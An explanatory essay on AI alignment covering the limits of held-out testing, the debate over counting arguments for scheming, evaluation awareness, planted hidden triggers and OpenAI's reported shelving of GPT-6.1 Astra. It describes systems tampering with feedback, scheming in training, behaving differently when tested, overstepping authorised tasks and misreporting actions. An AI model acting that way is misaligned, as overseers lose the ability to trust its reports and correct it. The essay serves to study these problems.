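Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems act as people intend. They worry mainly about systems that are more capable than the image classifiers and game-playing agents in the earlier experiments, and that can plan and may notice when they are being tested. They disagree about how much a good score on unseen cases reveals about what such a system is trying to do.

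### Two questions about a trained system

Alignment researchers ask whether the training objective expresses what people want, a problem usually called outer alignment. They also ask whether the trained system pursues that objective or something that merely coincided with it in training, which is usually called inner alignment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists both problems among the reasons some experts fear advanced AI. People find it hard to write a specification without a substantial gap between what it states and what they meant, and a system may fail to adopt even a correctly specified goal.

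A held-out score can't show whether the objective is right, because developers calculate the score from the objective. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. Suppose its developers test it in held-out rooms with 50 grams of dirt in each. A robot that cleans the floor once scores 50. A robot that then dumps the dirt and collects it again nine times scores 500. The second robot ranks far higher because the developers measured the dirt collected, when they should have measured the dirt left on the floor.

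A held-out score also cannot show which goal a system pursues. If one system pursues the objective and another pursues something else, but both behave identically on every case the training distribution can produce, they will get the same score on held-out data from that distribution.

1. Held-out cases come from that distribution, so A and B give the same outputs on them.
2. The score depends only on the outputs, so A and B get the same score, whether the developers use ten held-out cases or ten million.
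3. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities that they give to the evidence:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(score | A) / P(score | B)

4. The two probabilities are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

A developer who thought A ten times as likely as B before the test should think the same afterwards.

Real systems may differ on a few cases within the training distribution, and a large test can reveal such a difference. If A and B differ on a fraction p of cases, the chance that n independent held-out cases include at least one of these is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 10,000 cases, a difference that occurs once in a thousand cases will almost certainly appear, but one that occurs once in a million has only about a 1% chance of appearing. If the difference depends on a circumstance that training never included,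 like a coin in the middle of a CoinRun level, p is zero and a larger test set from the same distribution won't reveal it.

Learning the objective from people instead of writing it down doesn't remove the difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even an infinite amount of most kinds of data about human preferences would fit many different reward functions.

Whether a system was given the right goal and whether it adopted that goal are easier to separate in theory than in a real system. A system that learns from human feedback, for example, might discover how to take control of the mechanism that records the feedback. Dalrymple and colleagues treat this as a failure to adopt the intended goal, while Russell and colleagues discuss much the same case as a difficulty in giving a system the right values. Both readings are reasonable, because a system that takes over the recorder is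 pursuing the objective very well if the objective is a high recorded rating, but has learned something else if the objective is to do what the humans wish.

### Verification and validity in a 2015 research agenda

The agenda that Russell and colleagues published in *AI Magazine* in 2015 brought the engineers' distinction between verification and validation into alignment research as a distinction between verification and validity. The agenda grew out of a conference on the future of AI, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter based on it.

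In the agenda by Russell and colleagues, verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity concerns unwanted behaviour by a system that meets its formal requirements ("Did I build the right system?"). Both questions are Boehm's, with little changed except the pronoun and tense. Russell and colleagues added two more research areas, security against manipulation and human control, and summed up control as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

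A successful verification shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A verified system can still turn out badly if φ is false in the real world, or if people dislike what it does even though it satisfies ψ.

Hoeffding's guarantee for a held-out score fits this pattern closely. The assumption φ is that new cases are drawn independently from the same source as the held-out data, and the requirement ψ could be that the average loss stays below some figure. Distribution shift makes φ false, and a bad proxy makes ψ the wrong requirement. In the agenda's terms, a held-out score contributes to verification, but these two larger gaps between the score and performance in use are problems of validity.

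Russell and colleagues mostly use the terms this way. They discuss the bounds of statistical learning theory under verification, and note that these bounds mostly cover somewhat unrealistic settings and need very large samples. But they are not entirely consistent. In a later passage on long-term research, they say they had highlighted strong guarantees for machine learning under validity.

Their validity also differs from validation as systems engineers practise it. Russell and colleagues write that nobody can verify the specification itself, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no formal definition. A systems engineer would agree, and would then try the vacuum cleaner in some homes and observe what it did. Instead of such trials, the agenda proposes research on how learned concepts carry over to new situations and on how a system could infer people's preferences from their behaviour.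 One reason may be that Russell and colleagues expected failures of validity to do more harm as systems became more powerful and autonomous, and a trial is a poor way to discover an irreversible failure.

### "Validating" in a later proposal

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", which Russell and Tegmark also wrote, with 15 others, keeps the structure of the 2015 conditional but changes the vocabulary. The proposal requires a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states what effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a proof or a numerical bound that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

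| | Russell and colleagues | Dalrymple and colleagues | Held-out testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about the surroundings | φ | World model | New cases come from the same source as the held-out data |
| Requirement | ψ | Safety specification | A pass mark for the average loss |
| Check | Verification | Verifier | Scoring on held-out data |
| Whether the requirement serves people | Validity | No separate term | Outside the test |

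Dalrymple and colleagues use "validating" for the tests that developers run before release, including red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. In a footnote, they also use "validate" for the verifier's work. They do not use the word in its engineering sense, but they discuss the problem it addresses at length, as the difficulty of writing good specifications.

One text on AI alignment ranks ways of checking a system on a scale from 0 to 10. One-off tests are at level 1, standardised sets of tests at level 2 and sound bounds on the probability of failure at level 9. An ordinary test set would presumably be at level 2. Because the scale measures how well a check establishes that a system meets its specification, this supports the view that held-out testing is a weak form of verification.

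Dalrymple and colleagues do allow that extensive testing can support a numerical claim. If an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same operating domain. The word "probably" is needed because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. The conclusion also assumes that other drivers don't change. If they get used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the test miles will no longer represent conditions on the road.

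A proof has assumptions too. Suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and that somebody has proved the system safe over n steps according to the model. Then the system will be safe in the real world with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1%, this is about 90% over 100 steps and 14% over 2,000. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

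Even with a perfect world model, the specification could be wrong. A proxy for "harm" may fail once a capable system optimises for it, as reward models often do. The proposal would address this partly by publishing specifications in a form that regulators and the public can examine and dispute. This is the part of the proposal closest to validation in the engineering sense, because the people affected could object that a requirement doesn't express what they need.

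These points don't depend on anyone having misunderstood the word "validation". Confusion over the word is a risk that someone could reasonably expect, but the 2015 agenda, the later proposal, and the survey of medical papers by Kim and colleagues describe no case in which it misled anyone.

### The dispute over counting arguments

If a held-out score doesn't change the odds between two systems, those odds must be based on something else, such as a view about which systems training tends to produce. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against one influential view of this kind in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024).

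They were criticizing an argument about scheming that Joe Carlsmith, who studies AI risk, set out in his report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is a system that behaves well in training so that it can later pursue some other goal. The argument is that a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it will earn a high reward as a means to that goal. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than non-schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

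Belrose and Pope answer with a parody that wrongly predicts overfitting. A neural network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on data it has not seen, whereas a network that overfits can do almost anything on that data. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. Trained networks usually do well on held-out data, so something must be wrong with this reasoning.

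Belrose and Pope illustrate the parody with a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible addition problems and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits, and one chosen at random would get only about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. Yet the real network learned to add. The parody also implies that larger networks should overfit more, because they can represent more functions. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks in practice usually generalise better than narrow ones, and never worse if developers scale the training settings properly.

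Training can produce networks that fit their training data but do badly on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by adding a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on a validation set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and close to guessing on separate test data. Many had parameters close to those of an ordinary network that scored 98.5% on the test data, so ordinary training had found a good solution even though there were bad ones nearby.

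Belrose and Pope use the long record of successful held-out tests as evidence that training is much more likely to produce some of the networks that fit the data than others, so the number of networks of a given kind is a poor guide to how often training produces that kind. They do not claim that a held-out score reveals the goals of any one network. They trace the mistake of relying on such counts to the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should treat all outcomes as equally likely. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives every event a probability of one half.

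Belrose and Pope also doubt that a system has a definite inner goal beyond its behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. In a pond where nearly all such dots are flies, natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor thought this was a serious problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think there need not be an answer, because talk of goals is a way of summarising behaviour. In their view, training only has to produce systems that behave well "in all scenarios they are likely to encounter".

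This would make inner alignment much less mysterious, but it requires more than a held-out test can show, because a system is also likely to encounter situations outside the training distribution. If somebody moves the frog to a laboratory and rolls black pellets past it, whether it eats them will depend on whether it is trying to catch flies or black dots.

Critics of the essay gave several replies. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, argued that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted the ways of implementing each function. Suppose that a program has to fill exactly 1,000 bits of memory. If a simple rule takes up 100 bits, the other 900 can hold anything, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs contain the rule. If a table of memorised answers takes up 600 bits, only 2⁴⁰⁰ programs contain the table. Programs with the rule therefore outnumber those with the table by a factor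 of 2⁵⁰⁰, so counting programs correctly predicts that training will generalise. On this account, the parody shows only that counting carelessly gives bad predictions.

A careful count of goals would also have to give more weight to simple ones, so the result depends on which goals are simple. Defenders of the counting argument think a schemer's goal could be very simple, because almost any goal would do. Belrose and Pope doubt that abstract results about programs apply to neural networks, and think what researchers know about real networks counts against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape.

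A participant in a later exchange about Belrose and Pope's essay asked what counting possibilities adds once they are weighted by simplicity. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet anyone who has seen the tosses can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

The reply in the same exchange that bears most directly on held-out testing is that every goal is compatible with right answers in training, because a capable system with an unwanted goal would see that giving right answers was the best way to achieve it. The analogy with overfitting then fails. A network that has memorised its training data does badly on held-out data, which is how researchers know that training seldom produces one. A schemer, meaning a system that gives right answers to serve an unwanted goal, would do as well on held-out data as a system that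 shared its developers' goals, so the record of successful held-out tests would look the same if training had produced schemers.

This reply assumes a lot about the system, as its author acknowledged. The system has to understand that it is in training, have goals that extend beyond training and plan accordingly. The CoinRun agents could do none of this, and the author was unsure whether the description fits current language models. The author also accepted that deception takes extra computation, since a deceiver has to track both the truth and its story, and that counting arguments would be very weak evidence if scheming were already ruled out for other reasons.

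Carlsmith replies that his estimates apply only to systems that already pursue goals and that developers have trained on varied, lengthy tasks. He also relies on a looser version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until somebody finds a reason why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope object that people once felt the same way about overfitting. Carlsmith answers that they offer no alternative for when we know very little. If one of a town's 1,000 inhabitants is a murderer and there are no clues, it seems right to suspect each of them a little, and wrong to settle on one or dismiss the question.

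Belrose and Pope agree with their critics that networks generalise well to cases like those they were trained on. They disagree about whether this is evidence about a network's goals as well as its outputs. Belrose and Pope expect the biases that steer training away from memorising to steer it away from scheming too. Their critics expect those biases to be neutral between a schemer and a non-schemer that behave alike in training, or even to favour the schemer.

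The parody works against any argument that only counts possibilities. It doesn't justify Belrose and Pope's estimate that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is "perhaps 0.1% or less", because held-out tests could not have detected any schemers. For that estimate they need their other arguments, especially the ones about what real networks learn easily. The critics also need another argument to show that schemers are common, since a schemer's ability to pass a held-out test is only a reason not to count the test as evidence against scheming.

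*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post that cites Belrose and Pope, presents a version of the argument in which the goals compatible with human survival are a tiny fraction of all possible goals. As in Carlsmith's version, the conclusion holds only if there is no good reason to think that training favours those goals. The two sides have been arguing since 2024 about whether there is such a reason.

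### Tests that a system can recognise

A system can perform differently in tests and in use even if it has no hidden goals, and scheming is an extreme case of this problem. Dalrymple and colleagues call it a relatively strong assumption that test cases resemble those in use, and note that the assumption could fail if a system detects features that occur only in tests. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a system's ability to tell that it is being tested.

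Ordinary distribution shift is easier to deal with than evaluation awareness. If a hospital's new camera produces darker images than the old one, developers can add dark images to the test set. With evaluation awareness, the system's behaviour may depend on whatever distinguishes a test from use. More tests of the same kind would then have the same flaw, and developers would have to make the tests harder to recognise.

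OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Developers who had found at the start that the model seldom recognised their tests could not have relied on that finding at the end.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the possible effect. Suppose that a system misbehaves in a fraction b of the cases where it doesn't recognise a test, and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a fraction a of the test cases, the testers will observe a rate of misbehaviour of:

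(1 − a) × b

Suppose the true rate, b, is 5%. If the system recognises 2% of the tests, the testers will observe a rate of 4.9%, and if it recognises 20.6%, they will observe about 4.0%, so in both cases they will still see most of the problem. If it recognises 95% of the tests, they will observe only 0.25%, a twentieth of the true rate.

The calculation could be too optimistic because it assumes that recognition is equally likely in every case. A staged opportunity to steal a password may look more artificial than a request to summarise a report, and then the system would recognise the tests where misbehaviour is most likely. The calculation could also be too pessimistic, because a system that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, so 20.6% is not a rate of deception.

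A system that recognises a test could also look worse than it is. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. The institute stressed that the attacks took place in simulations. A model that recognised a simulation might attack more freely because nobody could get hurt. To interpret such a result, testers need to know what situation the model thought it was in, as well as what it did.

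Tests can miss serious problems even when a system cannot tell it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT extensively for several months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also cite a theoretical result that someone could plant a hidden trigger in a model that would be practically impossible for testers to detect unless they already knew it. Such a trigger is a stronger version of the secret phrase in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

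Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that tests alone can't justify high confidence in the most capable systems. They recommend combining tests with mathematical guarantees, study of a system's internal workings, and monitoring of the system while it is in use.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers of the most capable systems already judge them by much more than held-out loss. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, and in some tests had not accurately disclosed what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them.

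Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the model as more capable than its predecessor at complex tasks and less prone to stopping before a task is complete, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". But it sometimes used outside tools or services to finish a task even when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

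A test that counted only completed tasks would probably have favoured the new model, just as measuring the dirt collected favours the vacuum cleaner that empties its container. OpenAI found the problem because it also tested whether the model stayed within its authority and reported its actions truthfully. Someone first had to decide that users needed the model to do these things. The tests themselves look more like verification, since they compared the model with an internal standard that Jain said it "didn't quite meet".

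The press reports don't give failure rates or describe the tests in detail, so outsiders can't judge how large the problem was. They also don't establish which alignment problem the model had. If its training rewarded finished tasks and took too little account of overstepping, the objective was at fault. If its training did penalise overstepping, the model may have learned to avoid it only in situations like those in training. Each case would need a different remedy, and OpenAI said it would investigate the cause.

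Evaluation awareness makes a bad result like this one easier to interpret than a good one. The model's behaviour in the tests is direct evidence that it can overstep its authority and misreport what it did, unless it took the tests for harmless exercises. If it had passed, OpenAI would have needed a further reason to believe it would behave the same way with real users.
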